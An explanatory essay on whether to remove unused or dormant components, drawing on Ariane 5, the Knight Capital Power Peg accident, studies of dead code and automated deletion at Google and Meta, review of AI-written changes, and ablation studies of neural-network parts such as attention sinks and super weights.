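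A declared limit on BH would not have shown that the function was unnecessary, and the programmers could have made the conversion safe while still leaving the function running. In *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, Le Lann argued that running this unnecessary function was the root of the accident, and that only engineers who understood Ariane 5 as a whole could have known it was unnecessary.

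The Board's first recommendation was to switch alignment off immediately after lift-off and, more generally, to run no software in flight "unless it is needed". According to Le Lann, flights 502 and 503 flew with alignment disabled after lift-off, and both reached orbit. ESA's *Ariane 502 launch campaign* (1997) records that the project had made other changes to the electrical systems and software, so these flights don't isolate the effect of disabling alignment.

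## Knight Capital: unused code that ran again

The American trading firm Knight Capital also kept a function, called Power Peg, that it no longer needed. Power Peg had not run for about nine years when it started again on the morning of 1 August 2012. Within 45 minutes, Knight had made trades that cost it more than $460 million.

Most of the public evidence comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stockbrokers. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings. John Allspaw (2013), an engineer in web operations, warned in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* that a regulator looks for broken rules, and that its order does not replace an investigation based on the accounts of the people involved. The SEC did not explain some important decisions, including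 why Knight kept Power Peg.

### The router and its counter

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from the firm's other systems and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues. To fill a parent order for 1,000 shares, it might send ten child orders for 100 shares each.

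While Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares already traded for each parent order, and the code stopped sending child orders once the parent was full. The SEC didn't say what kind of order Power Peg handled. A *flag*, a yes-or-no setting, switched Power Peg on. The flag was probably a field in each order rather than a switch on the server, as a reader of Doug Seven's *Knightmare* (2014), a popular retelling, pointed out.

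Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but, according to the SEC, "elected to leave" it on the servers that handled live trades. Doug Seven called the code's survival a mystery but "not the point", and a reader replied that it was exactly the point. Knight had little immediate reason to remove the function, since orders no longer carried the flag and deleting it wouldn't have changed any trades.

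In 2005, Knight wanted to use the counter in another application and moved it to an earlier point in the router's code. The move disabled the counter within Power Peg. The SEC didn't publish the code, but this invented version shows how such a move can do that:

```python
# while Power Peg was in use
while True:
    filled = shares_filled(parent)
    if filled >= parent.size:
        break
    send_child_order(parent)

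# after the move
filled = shares_filled(parent)
while True:
    if filled >= parent.size:
        break
    send_child_order(parent)
```

The original loop counts the filled shares before every child order and stops when there are enough. The altered version counts them only once, before sending any orders, so `filled` stays at zero and the loop never ends. A test with a single small order would have exposed the fault, but Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the move.

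In *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, Jayanth Varma (2013) considered this the firm's biggest failure and argued that firms should have to test any code they leave in a system, even if it is unused. If Knight had found and repaired the fault, Power Peg could still have started by accident in 2012, but it would have stopped once each order was filled. Varma's rule also makes unused code more work to keep, so a firm that had to retest Power Peg after every change to the router would soon have had a good reason to delete it.

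### One flag with two meanings

The New York Stock Exchange planned to launch its Retail Liquidity Program, which offered small investors better prices, on 1 August 2012. The SEC had approved it only on 3 July. Fortune's *In Knight Capital fiasco a flurry of rule changes* (2012) counted 35 changes to the exchange's trading rules that year, each of which could require firms to update their systems.

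Knight wrote new router code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's old flag for the new retail function. The SEC found that Knight had planned this reuse, although *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019) calls it inadvertent. Knight intended to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that setting the flag to "yes" would start the retail function instead.

The plan was safe only if every server had the new code before the first flagged order arrived:

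| Code on the server | Order arrives with the old flag set to "yes" | Order arrives with a brand-new flag set to "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| New | The retail function runs | The retail function runs |
| Old | Power Peg runs and doesn't stop | Power Peg stays off |

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician didn't copy it to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. Some later accounts blame a deployment script, which the SEC's findings don't mention. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) says the script failed silently, and *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) adds that it failed when network connections dropped.

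Knight tried to delete Power Peg nine years after it stopped using the code, and succeeded on seven of eight servers.

### The morning of 1 August

From about 8:01, retail orders for pre-market trading caused one of Knight's internal systems to send e-mails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". By the time the market opened at 9:30, a group of Knight staff had received 97 of them. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in. Anyone who did would have had to recognise the name of a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. Allspaw asked whether staff had seen such messages before and whether they had any reason to trust them. The SEC didn't establish either point.

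After 9:30, the seven updated servers handled the retail orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it didn't pass this information to the router.

Power Peg processed only 212 parent orders, but the router turned them into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. That is about 19,000 trades for each parent order, or 1,500 a second for 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. The loss came to about 7 per cent of the combined value of these positions. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all the trades, and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

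According to Seven, Knight had about $365 million in cash and equivalents the day before, less than it lost that morning. Its shares fell by three-quarters in two days, as the Associated Press reported in *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). A group of investors rescued the firm with $400 million, according to Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012), and it merged with a rival, Getco, the following year. Seven and others write incorrectly that it went bankrupt.

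### Why removing the new code made things worse

Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so the router kept trading while its technology staff looked for the cause. In one attempt to stop the trades, the staff uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it. This restored the old code, including Power Peg, while orders with the flag set to "yes" were still arriving, and those servers began to send endless child orders too. The SEC gave no breakdown, but if the flagged orders were spread evenly across the eight servers, the share that reached Power Peg would have risen from one in eight to all of them.

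Allspaw defended the attempt to roll back. Engineers commonly return to the last working version when a new release seems to cause trouble. But the old router had worked only because none of its orders carried the flag. Eric Minick, commenting on Seven's post, noted that Knight had rolled back one subsystem rather than the whole system. Restoring the old order format as well, so that no order carried the flag, would have kept Power Peg off.

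*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists automated rollback among the controls suited to this kind of failure. Automatically rolling back only the router would have had the same effect sooner than the manual rollback did.

### Which change would have been enough?

Using a new flag would have been the simplest way to prevent the accident. *Miscomputation in software* (2017) similarly suggests adding a new kind of message instead of giving an old flag a second meaning. The forgotten server would then have failed to offer the retail function and might have rejected some orders, but it wouldn't have started Power Peg. Uninstalling the new code wouldn't have started Power Peg either. Knight may have had a reason to reuse the flag, such as a shortage of space in the order format, but the SEC didn't report one.

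Deleting Power Peg earlier would have given the same protection, provided Knight removed it from every server before reusing the flag. One of Seven's readers proposed deleting the old function, installing and verifying the result, and only then adding the new function. Knight deleted and replaced the function in one release, so a server that missed the release kept the old function and also received orders that would start it.

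A deployment check is a less complete safeguard. The SEC thought that a simple double-check could have found the missed server and prevented the accident. But even if all eight servers had received the new code, an ordinary bug in the retail function could have led Knight to uninstall that code. If flagged orders had still been arriving, Power Peg would then have started on all eight servers.

Software could do part of the checking. *Automatic Quality Assurance and Release (Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 18122)* (2018) proposes a warning when someone turns on a flag whose code hasn't changed recently. At Knight, the code behind the flag was new on seven servers, so the warning would have worked only if it checked each server separately.

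An automatic limit could have kept the accident small, though it wouldn't have stopped Power Peg from running. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the account to anything that could stop trading. Knight's final positions totalled about $6.65 billion, so they grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit within the first second. If Knight had set an automatic limit of $50 million, the router would have reached it in about 20 seconds, and a loss of 7 per cent on that position would have been $3.5 million.

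Knight relied on people to watch its positions. Senior staff noticed a large position building in the account when the market opened, but the monitoring screen didn't show the limits, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where each had come from.

Varma doubted that the router needed its own controls, arguing that code called only by other code wouldn't normally repeat the caller's checks, just as a program doesn't check the customer's password again in every routine. Relying on earlier checks works for errors in the input, but the 212 parent orders were valid. The error arose inside the router, after those checks, so only a control on its output could have caught it. The SEC suggested comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it.

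The strongest argument for a limit is that it can work even if nobody knows which component will fail. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend exercise. The firm changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but didn't consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders. After the settlement, Daniel Hawke, the head of the SEC's market abuse unit, said that brokers must ask of each component what would happen if it malfunctioned and what would limit the harm (SEC, 2013).

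Allspaw objects to lists of what people should have done, because they don't explain why those people acted as they did. Nobody at Knight knew in July that one server was out of date, and the $460 million loss makes every earlier decision look worse than it did at the time. His objection is a good reason not to treat the technician's omission as the whole explanation. Of the remedies, the new flag and the limit are still the best, because neither required anyone to notice the missed server.

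### What nine quiet years could show

An order with the right flag could start Power Peg at any time, even though it looked like dead code. Because it was dormant during normal trading, Knight's records of that trading contained no information about whether it worked.

Suppose that an engineer in 2005 had put the chance that the move had broken Power Peg at 5 per cent. On a day when no order carries the flag, trading is equally normal whether the function is broken or sound. Bayes' rule gives

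```
new chance = (0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.05
```

and the answer is the same after one such day or seven years of them. Now suppose that Power Peg had run every day, and that a broken version had a 50 per cent chance of causing visible trouble each time. Ten normal days would have reduced the chance to

```
(0.05 × 0.5¹⁰) / (0.05 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.95) ≈ 0.00005
```

or about one in 20,000.

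The quiet years were instead evidence that Knight could trade without Power Peg. In the removal rule, they lowered *p*, the chance that the function was needed, but did not change *q*, the chance that keeping it would cause an accident. On 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly without the function until Knight put it back.

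## How maintainers decide whether to delete code they do not understand

Knight's engineers knew that the firm had stopped using Power Peg, but maintainers of an old program often don't know whether a piece of code is still in use. In *A Multi-Study Investigation Into Dead Code*, Romano, Vendome and colleagues cite a 1998 report on an industrial system in which 30 to 50 per cent of the code was not understood by any of its developers at the time and turned out to be dead.

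Romano and colleagues looked for dead methods (a method is a function that belongs to a class of objects) in 35 open-source Java programs. They found some in all but three, and in the median program 12 per cent of methods were dead. They could trace the history of 13 programs. Three never had any dead methods, five kept the same number throughout, and in the other five the number rose and fell. One program gained 60 dead methods in a single version and lost them in the next.

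### Why developers leave it in place

Romano and colleagues also interviewed six software professionals with four to ten years' experience. Some of them wrote dead code on purpose. One developer, after adapting a program to a manufacturer's 2014 and 2015 televisions, added unused code for the 2016 models. Other code becomes dead without anyone noticing when someone removes the last call to it, or is already dead when developers take over software from another company.

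The interviewees agreed that dead code makes a program harder to understand and change. They deleted it if that was easy and safe, postponed deletion if it would take a lot of work, and left the code alone if deletion was risky, sometimes adding a comment to warn the next reader. With inherited software, managers advised against deleting even code that developers had recognised as dead. One project manager explained that if the deletion introduces a bug, the customer can ask why anyone modified working code.

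His answer shows why a developer may keep code even when the removal rule favors deleting it. Developers who wrongly remove code get blamed for the damage, *D*, but nobody will ask them to account for the upkeep, *M*, of code they keep, because it is spread over everyone who later has to read that code.

In *Is Static Analysis Able to Identify Unnecessary Source Code?*, Haas, Niedermayr and colleagues (2019) asked developers to judge code that a tool had proposed for deletion. The tool selected files that had changed little in recent years (the most stable third) and that few other files depended on (the least central tenth). It then grouped neighbouring files and proposed the ten largest groups in each system. The study covered 14 systems, but developers reviewed proposals for only five. They confirmed that 17 of those 50 proposals (34 per cent) contained unnecessary code.

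They deleted only 20 per cent of the proposals shortly afterwards. Even that figure seems to include some promises, because the accounts of the individual teams describe seven completed deletions, not ten. The teams had various reasons for waiting:

- At Elasticsearch, a search engine, the three confirmed proposals concerned a copy of another project that the program still used. The team was phasing it out slowly.
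- On a commercial business system, developers disagreed about code for a data migration. The migration was over, but some of them wanted to keep the code to avoid any risk.
- A core developer of Mockito, a testing library, deleted three groups of files but wanted to discuss another with his team first.

Developers did not confirm some of the proposals. Nobody on the business system knew one very old piece of code well enough to judge it. The two developers of Jenkins, an automation server with thousands of plug-ins, rejected all ten proposals for their system because a plug-in they had never seen might depend on any of the files. Haas and colleagues suspected that incentives also mattered, because developers get little credit for deleting code and "big trouble" if someone still needs it. They didn't test this, but it fits what the project manager told Romano's group.

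In *Removing Kode*, George Neville-Neil, writing as the columnist Kode Vicious, tells programmers to delete truly dead code at once, because version control keeps every past version and can restore it. An unused feature also gives attackers another way in, and he calls "If it ain't broke" a foolish reason to keep one. He says a system has much bigger problems if removing a feature can break the whole thing.

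Maintainers of an inherited system have to live with any problems caused by deleting code they do not understand. Version control makes the code easy to restore, but it can't undo what happened while the code was missing, such as a month of wrong invoices.

### What it costs to keep

Dead code can waste a programmer's time, as it can in LaTeXDraw, an open-source drawing program. Its class for dots has two methods, `rescaleX` and `rescaleY`, that never run, because the program calls them only on figures inside a container and doesn't let containers hold dots. When a user resizes a dot, the program calls `setWidth` instead. A newcomer who has to change how dots scale will probably search for "dot" and "scale", find `rescaleX`, edit it, and wonder why nothing happens. Making the program call `rescaleX` wouldn't help either, because the method has a bug that moves the dot instead of resizing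 it.

Romano and colleagues measured this kind of confusion in experiments with 83 students. They gave each student either an original program or a copy from which one of the researchers had removed the dead methods and classes, without telling the students which. In three of the four experiments, students answered five questions about how the program worked.

| Program | Students | Fully correct answers, dead code removed | Fully correct answers, dead code present |
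|---|---|---|---|
| LaTazza, 1,291 lines | 47 | 68% | 55% |
| aTunes, 42,357 lines | 19 | 51% | 20% |
| aTunes | 11 | 48% | 13% |

Both groups took about the same time, so the students with dead code didn't work longer. They simply got more wrong.

These differences are large, but Romano and colleagues chose questions that related to the dead code. Only about 7 per cent of the methods in aTunes were dead, so a question about a randomly chosen part of the program would often have nothing to do with them. The experiments show how much dead code can mislead someone who runs into it, but it would hinder people less on an average day.

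Dead code had less effect when students changed the program. After answering the questions, the 47 students who had studied LaTazza made five changes to it. The group with dead code got 53 per cent of the changes right and the group without it got 54 per cent, in almost the same time. Students edited dead code on 14 occasions, and their solution was wrong in ten of them, but this wasn't enough to make a clear difference between the groups' results.

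In the fourth experiment, six students had to change LaTeXDraw without having studied it first. The three whose version had no dead code completed five of their twelve changes correctly and took 153 minutes on average, while the other three completed four of twelve and took 182 minutes. A difference of one correct change is too small to be evidence, and times within the first group ranged from 87 to 259 minutes. It is more telling that two of the three students with dead code edited dead methods, apparently without realising it. Romano and colleagues suggest that familiarity protected the LaTazza students, who had needed to read most of the program beforehand. LaTazza is also about a fiftieth of the size of LaTeXDraw, which may have helped as much.

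In *How Much Does Unused Code Matter for Maintenance?*, a study of professionals, Eder, Junker and colleagues found that unused code did little harm. They followed a damage-prediction system at the reinsurance company Munich Re for two years, up to early 2011. About 150 experts used the system. The researchers attached a recorder to every method, which noted the first call and then removed itself to avoid slowing the system down. Because the system restarted every day, they could tell on which days each method had run.

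One study tracked 25,390 methods through 19 versions, leaving out tests and batch jobs that never run in the live system. A quarter of the methods never ran. Developers had modified about 8 per cent of these unused methods, compared with 29 per cent of the used ones (the paper's text says 40.7 per cent, but its counts give 29). Unused methods received 7.6 per cent of all modifications.

Some of that work was useful, since some unused methods handle errors that happened not to occur. Eder and colleagues reviewed 27 randomly chosen cases with one of the developers. Nine methods were unnecessary, and another four had since been deleted or moved. Counting all 13 as waste, they estimated that 3.6 per cent of all modifications were needless. Counting only the nine gives 2.5 per cent. They concluded that unused code was not a severe problem for maintaining this system.

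Most of the Munich Re developers had worked on the system from the start, and Eder and colleagues expected more waste in teams with higher turnover. They also counted modifications, not time spent reading, and reading is where Romano's students had the most trouble. The two studies are therefore compatible. Dead code adds little work when the team knows the program well, but more when it is taken over by newcomers, who are also least able to tell which parts are dead.

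### A job that runs once a year

Developers who don't know what a function does usually look for two kinds of evidence. *Static analysis* examines the source code without running it and works out which parts can call which. A *usage log* records what actually runs. Both can be wrong about the same function, as in this invented accounting program:

```python
JOBS = {"12-31": "close_year"}

def run_jobs(today):
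    if today in JOBS:
        globals()[JOBS[today]]()
```

A dormant function can look like dead code. For example, a program might close the annual accounts on 31 December by looking up the text "close_year" and running the function of that name. No line calls `close_year()` directly, so a simple static analysis lists it as dead, and a log from January to October shows no runs. A maintainer who relies on these two independent sources and deletes the function in November will see no problem until 31 December.

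Logging for longer gives better evidence that a function is unused, but the evidence improves slowly. A 90-day log that starts on a random date has about a 25 per cent chance of including 31 December. If a maintainer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a function runs only on that date each year, 90 days without a recorded use lower that chance only to 3.8 per cent. A full year of logs would record a yearly job, but not one that runs only in leap years or after a disk failure. When Haas and colleagues used logs to check their tool, they recorded between 6 and 16 months and made sure to include critical periods such as the end of the year. They developed a static method partly because a team planning a migration can't usually wait that long.

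Static analysis can mark needed code as dead and miss code that nobody needs. Haas and colleagues ran UCDetector, a dead-code finder for Java, on 241 classes that developers had judged necessary or unnecessary. It marked 76 as dead, but developers needed 52 of those. Most of these errors occurred because the program loaded the classes by name while running. Of the 62 classes that developers considered unnecessary, 18 were still reachable, so no check for unreachable code could have found them.

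Usage logs can also make unneeded code look useful. Ariane 5's alignment function ran during the flight, so a log would have listed it as active. Romano's interviewees said that a debugger can show that code runs, but not that it will never run.

A bug can also be the reason code never runs. At Munich Re, Eder and colleagues found an unused method that should have checked data before it went into the database. Nobody had connected it properly, so users could store inconsistent records. The right response was to connect it. Deleting it would have left the system's behaviour unchanged but removed the best clue to the fault.

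### Deleting code automatically at Google and Meta

Google and Meta have so much code that they delete it with automatic tools, which combine static analysis with usage logs. Norman (2023), an engineer at Google, describes its tool, Sensenmann, named after the German figure of Death. It works roughly like this:

1. Google's build system records which libraries each program needs. Together these records form a *dependency graph*, a map of what relies on what.
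2. Each internal program writes a log entry when it runs.
3. Sensenmann marks recently used programs as live, along with everything they depend on.
4. It proposes deleting what is left, such as a program that last ran over a year ago and a library that only this program used.
5. Engineers review each proposal.

Tests complicate the third step. Google's testing system runs every test automatically, including tests of libraries that no real program uses. If a test run counted as use, a dead library with a test would never be deleted. Sensenmann therefore treats a library and its test as depending on each other, so it keeps or deletes them together.

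Sensenmann has to determine which library a test is for. A test of a compression program may use two libraries, one to compress and one to decompress, and test both. A test of a web server may also use two libraries, but test only the server and use the other to prepare web addresses. The dependency graph looks the same in both cases. Sensenmann currently guesses by picking the library whose name is most similar to the test's.

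Meta's Systematic Code and Asset Removal Framework (SCARF) works on individual functions and variables. Meta's *automating dead code cleanup* (2023) gives the example of a table that sends requests for the address `/photos/` to code called `PhotosController`. Because the table refers to the controller, static analysis can't rule out that the controller is in use. If the logs show that nobody requests `/photos/` any more, SCARF can delete both the table entry and the controller.

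An earlier version of SCARF, Meta's tool for removing dead code, checked each item separately for references from other code. It therefore missed groups of dead functions that referred only to one another. When Meta switched to analysing the whole dependency graph, it removed nearly 50 per cent more dead code from one of its largest codebases.

Before deleting anything, SCARF also searches Meta's code for the plain text of its name. That search would have prevented the deletion of the accounting job, whose name appears in the `JOBS` table, but not of a function whose name the program assembles as it runs. The search also keeps some dead code, which Meta accepts because it considers wrong deletions the more serious error.

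By 2023, Sensenmann was submitting more than 1,000 proposals a week and had deleted nearly 5 per cent of all C++ code at Google. Meta's SCARF had deleted more than 100 million lines over five years in more than 370,000 change requests, or about 270 lines per request. The abstract of the conference paper *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) says that SCARF deleted 104 million lines "in the last year alone". Meta's *automating product deprecation* (2023) also gives five years for the code and uses "the last year" only for deleted data, so the abstract probably applied the period for data to the code by mistake.

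Engineers normally review SCARF's proposals, although SCARF can merge changes without review in some languages where Meta trusts its analysis. Reviewers catch some mistakes, typically proposals to delete code that runs in a way the graph doesn't yet cover, but other mistakes have reached production. Meta says it has further safeguards for these cases but doesn't say how many there have been or how much damage they did. Norman doesn't give an error rate for Sensenmann either. He mentions a blocklist for code that the tool should leave alone, such as example programs or programs that run where Google can't log them, but someone has to know about these exceptions to list them.

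Norman reports that engineers gave more negative than positive feedback on automatic proposals to delete code they had written, and that part of the team's job was to reassure them that they could reverse a deletion. He also cites an estimate that automatic deletion had saved tens of times as much maintenance effort as it required, but does not explain how Google arrived at it.

Neither company waits for proof that code is inert. Meta discusses a feature built for a large event that takes place once every few years. The code is dormant between events, and Meta thinks building a new version for the next one is usually better than maintaining the old one until then. Meta also discusses a discontinued product that still receives one request a day. SCARF doesn't automatically delete code that receives any traffic, but an engineer can override it, and Meta calls the timing of the deletion a business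 decision. In both cases *D* is small enough that some chance of the code being needed doesn't matter. Meta is more careful where a mistake could destroy data, which it may not be able to recover.

Deleting code can also lower *q*, the chance that keeping a component causes an accident. Uber's *Introducing Piranha* describes a tool that removes code left behind by old feature flags. Uber removes this code partly because an error in the flag management system could make it run again, much as a reused flag restarted Power Peg.

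### Code written by AI

All these methods help maintainers deal with code that somebody once understood. But a change written by an AI system may enter a program without anyone having read it closely. The clearest measurements so far concern *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that other developers can review before they are added to the program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company before and after it introduced what the study calls a "2x mandate". AI came to write about 90 per cent of pull requests. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

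The change is larger than it looks from the percentage alone. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 89 had a human review and 11 didn't. If the later figures apply to the same months, those 100 had grown to 310. About 211 of these had a human review, more than twice as many as before, and 99 didn't, nine times as many as before.

Reviewers also approved about twice as many changes without comment, but they didn't treat AI-written changes more leniently than others. The study compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. It found that AI-written ones received about 9 per cent more human comments after the mandate and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance. Late in the period, the company shortened the delay by sending many changes through AI review and automatic approval.

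Evidence from open-source projects is more reassuring. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that publish AI software. By the end of the study period, 17 per cent showed traces of AI use. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without such traces, the same as in early 2024, before AI agents were in use. The review rate for those with traces was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor.

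An invented example shows how weighting can create a gap in review rates. Nine people each submit ten AI-written changes, and reviewers look at eight of each person's ten. A tenth person submits 910, and reviewers look at half of them. The review rate is 53 per cent across all changes, but the average of each person's rate is 77 per cent, which is close to normal. The gap in the open-source projects may likewise come from a few prolific contributors rather than from how people treat AI-written code in general.

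Some contributors get much less review. Among those the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30 per cent. It had been only about 50 per cent in early 2024, so AI can't explain all of the difference between them and other contributors. If developers used AI without leaving traces, the comparison would count their changes as human-written, which could hide part of a real gap.

Neither set of review rates measures how much AI-written code is duplicated, unused or poorly understood. A reviewer can approve a change without understanding it, and developers may understand changes that nobody reviewed. Romano's results give some reason for concern if developers review less. Dead code did no measurable harm to students who had first studied the program, and reviewing each other's changes is one way developers get to know a program. But those were small experiments with students,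 years before AI agents wrote much code. Eder's approach would give a more direct answer. A company that already labels AI-written changes could log which methods run over a year or two, and compare how many AI-written and human-written methods never run.

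## Parts of trained networks that cannot be removed

A maintainer can read inherited AI-written code, but the parts of a trained neural network are numbers that nobody chose. Training sets these numbers, called *weights*, through many small adjustments that reduce the network's error, and they then stay fixed. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes on a result, called an *activation*, which changes with the input. A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a list of several thousand activations, and every layer adds to the numbers in that list. *Attention* carries information from one token to another. An attention *head* scores the current token and the earlier ones, converts the scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent, and uses those shares to average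 the tokens' *values*, which are lists of numbers computed from each token.

No weight has a designer who could explain it, so researchers often investigate a part by removing it.

### Deleting units one at a time

One popular way to explain an image-recognition network was to look for units with an obvious meaning, such as a unit that responds mainly to cats. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such units matter more than others. They scored how strongly each unit prefers one class of image:

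```
selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)
```

Here a is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and b is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8.

They then clamped units to zero, much as Thompson clamped the cells of his circuit, and measured how much worse the network performed. In a network that read handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to zero. In a network that classified small photographs, it was −0.428, so the selective units mattered less than the others, mainly in the early layers. In a larger network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, selective units were also no more important than the others.

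*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argued in reply that an average over all classes can hide serious damage to one of them. Suppose a network sorts images into 1,000 equally common classes, and removing a unit cuts its accuracy on one class from 80 to 20 per cent. That alone lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points. In the paper's class-by-class measurements, removing a single unit often did significant damage to accuracy on a few classes, and the unit's selectivity predicted that damage reasonably well. The two results are compatible because a unit can be important for recognising cats and still make little difference to average accuracy.

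Morcos and colleagues also compared networks that had learned real patterns with networks that could only memorise, because their training images had shuffled labels. The memorising networks lost accuracy much faster as more units were removed. This suggested that computation in a good network is spread widely enough for the network to survive the loss of almost any small part. Large language models contain some striking exceptions.

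### The first four tokens

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found one exception while trying to save memory. During a long conversation, a language model stores data about every past token, so its memory use keeps growing. Keeping only the data for the most recent tokens stops this growth, but it made the models fail.

They measured the damage as *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Llama-2-13B, a model from Meta, read a book of 65,000 tokens with room for 1,024 of them in memory:

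| Tokens kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The last 1,024 | 5,158.07 |
| The first 4 and the last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and the last 1,020 | 5.60 |

The opening words of a book have little bearing on a sentence tens of thousands of tokens later. Four blank lines worked almost as well in their place, which confirmed that their meaning was not what mattered. Xiao and colleagues then found that in Llama-2-7B, a smaller model of the same family, heads in all but the bottom two layers attended heavily to the first token whatever the text was. They named such tokens *attention sinks*.

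The effect was just as clear in question answering. On a continuous stream of easy science questions, the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2 got 0.12 per cent right when it kept only recent tokens and 91.37 per cent when it also kept the first four. Some models depended on their sinks much less. On another set of books, dropping the first tokens raised Falcon-7B's perplexity only from 12.12 to 17.90.

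### Somewhere harmless to look

The leading explanation starts with *softmax*, the formula that turns a head's scores into shares:

```
share of token i = e^(score i) / (sum of e^(score) over all the tokens)
```

An attention head's weights always add up to one, so even when no token is useful, the head still mixes information from some tokens into its output.

A head might give four tokens scores of 8, 0, 0 and 0. Since e⁸ is about 2,981 and e⁰ is 1, the first token gets 2,981/2,984 of the attention, or 99.9 per cent, and the others get about 0.03 per cent each. If the first token has a value of 0 and each of the others has a value of 10 (real values are long lists of numbers), the head outputs about 0.01, which adds practically nothing to the model's calculation. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that when one token gets all the attention, rather than nearly all, the output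 is zero only if that token's value is zero.

The same example shows why removing the sink is so harmful. Without the first token, the remaining scores are 0, 0 and 0, so each token gets a third of the attention. The output of a head that should contribute nothing then rises a thousandfold, from 0.01 to 10. In a real model, this can happen in many heads at once.

Lowering every score equally would not change the head's attention, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If all four tokens scored −8, each would still get a quarter of the attention. Xiao and colleagues thought that the first token usually becomes the sink because every later token can attend to it, whereas the tokens before one in the middle of a text cannot attend to that one.

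If this account is right, a model with a dedicated sink token shouldn't need to use ordinary tokens as sinks. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with the same dummy token at the start of every training text. With only that token and the recent ones, it reached a perplexity of 18.01. An ordinary model of the same size reached 18.49 with one initial token and the recent ones, and 18.05 with two initial tokens.

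### From the sink to a single weight

The softmax account explains why a model uses a sink, but not how a head recognises the first token when the text there could be anything. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few enormous activations clearly mark this token. When LLaMA2-7B reads a short sentence, each layer has about 40,000 activations across all the tokens, and at most four are enormous. The largest is over 2,000, about 10,000 times the typical size. The enormous activations always occur at positions 1415 and 2533 in a token's list of activations, and only for the first token and the first full stop or line break.

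Sun and colleagues tested whether the model needs these *massive activations* by changing them at the layer where they first appear:

| Change to LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their usual average | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. The model therefore depends on the massive activations, but they contain almost no information about the text, because replacing them with a constant works just as well. After they appear, attention concentrates on the tokens that carry them.

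Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced the unusually large activations to individual weights. An activation is a sum of products, so a very large input multiplied by a very large weight can dominate the sum. Using a single prompt, they identified the weight from the positions of spikes in a layer's input and output. In Llama-7B, which has nearly seven billion weights, setting this one to zero cut average accuracy from 70.11 to 35.14 per cent, about what guessing would give, and raised perplexity on one test text from 5.67 to 1,211. Setting the 7,000 other largest weights to zero, including some larger than the critical one, left accuracy at 69.22 per cent.

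Yu and colleagues called this weight a *super weight*. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent. Without the super weight, its first choice was "the", at 9.0 per cent. Removing the weight shrank the massive activation by 75 per cent, but restoring it recovered only about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in some other way. For LLaMA2-7B, they list a super weight whose output goes to position 2533, one of the two positions where Sun and colleagues had found massive activations.

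The result has held up in a replication, but it is less clear how common super weights are. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set the weights on Yu's list to zero in five models, and all five collapsed. In five other models they zeroed the two largest weights they could find in the relevant layers, and nothing happened. They concluded that super weights aren't universal, but their search may have missed some in those five models, because Yu's test with 7,000 large weights had already shown that size is a poor guide to which weights are critical.

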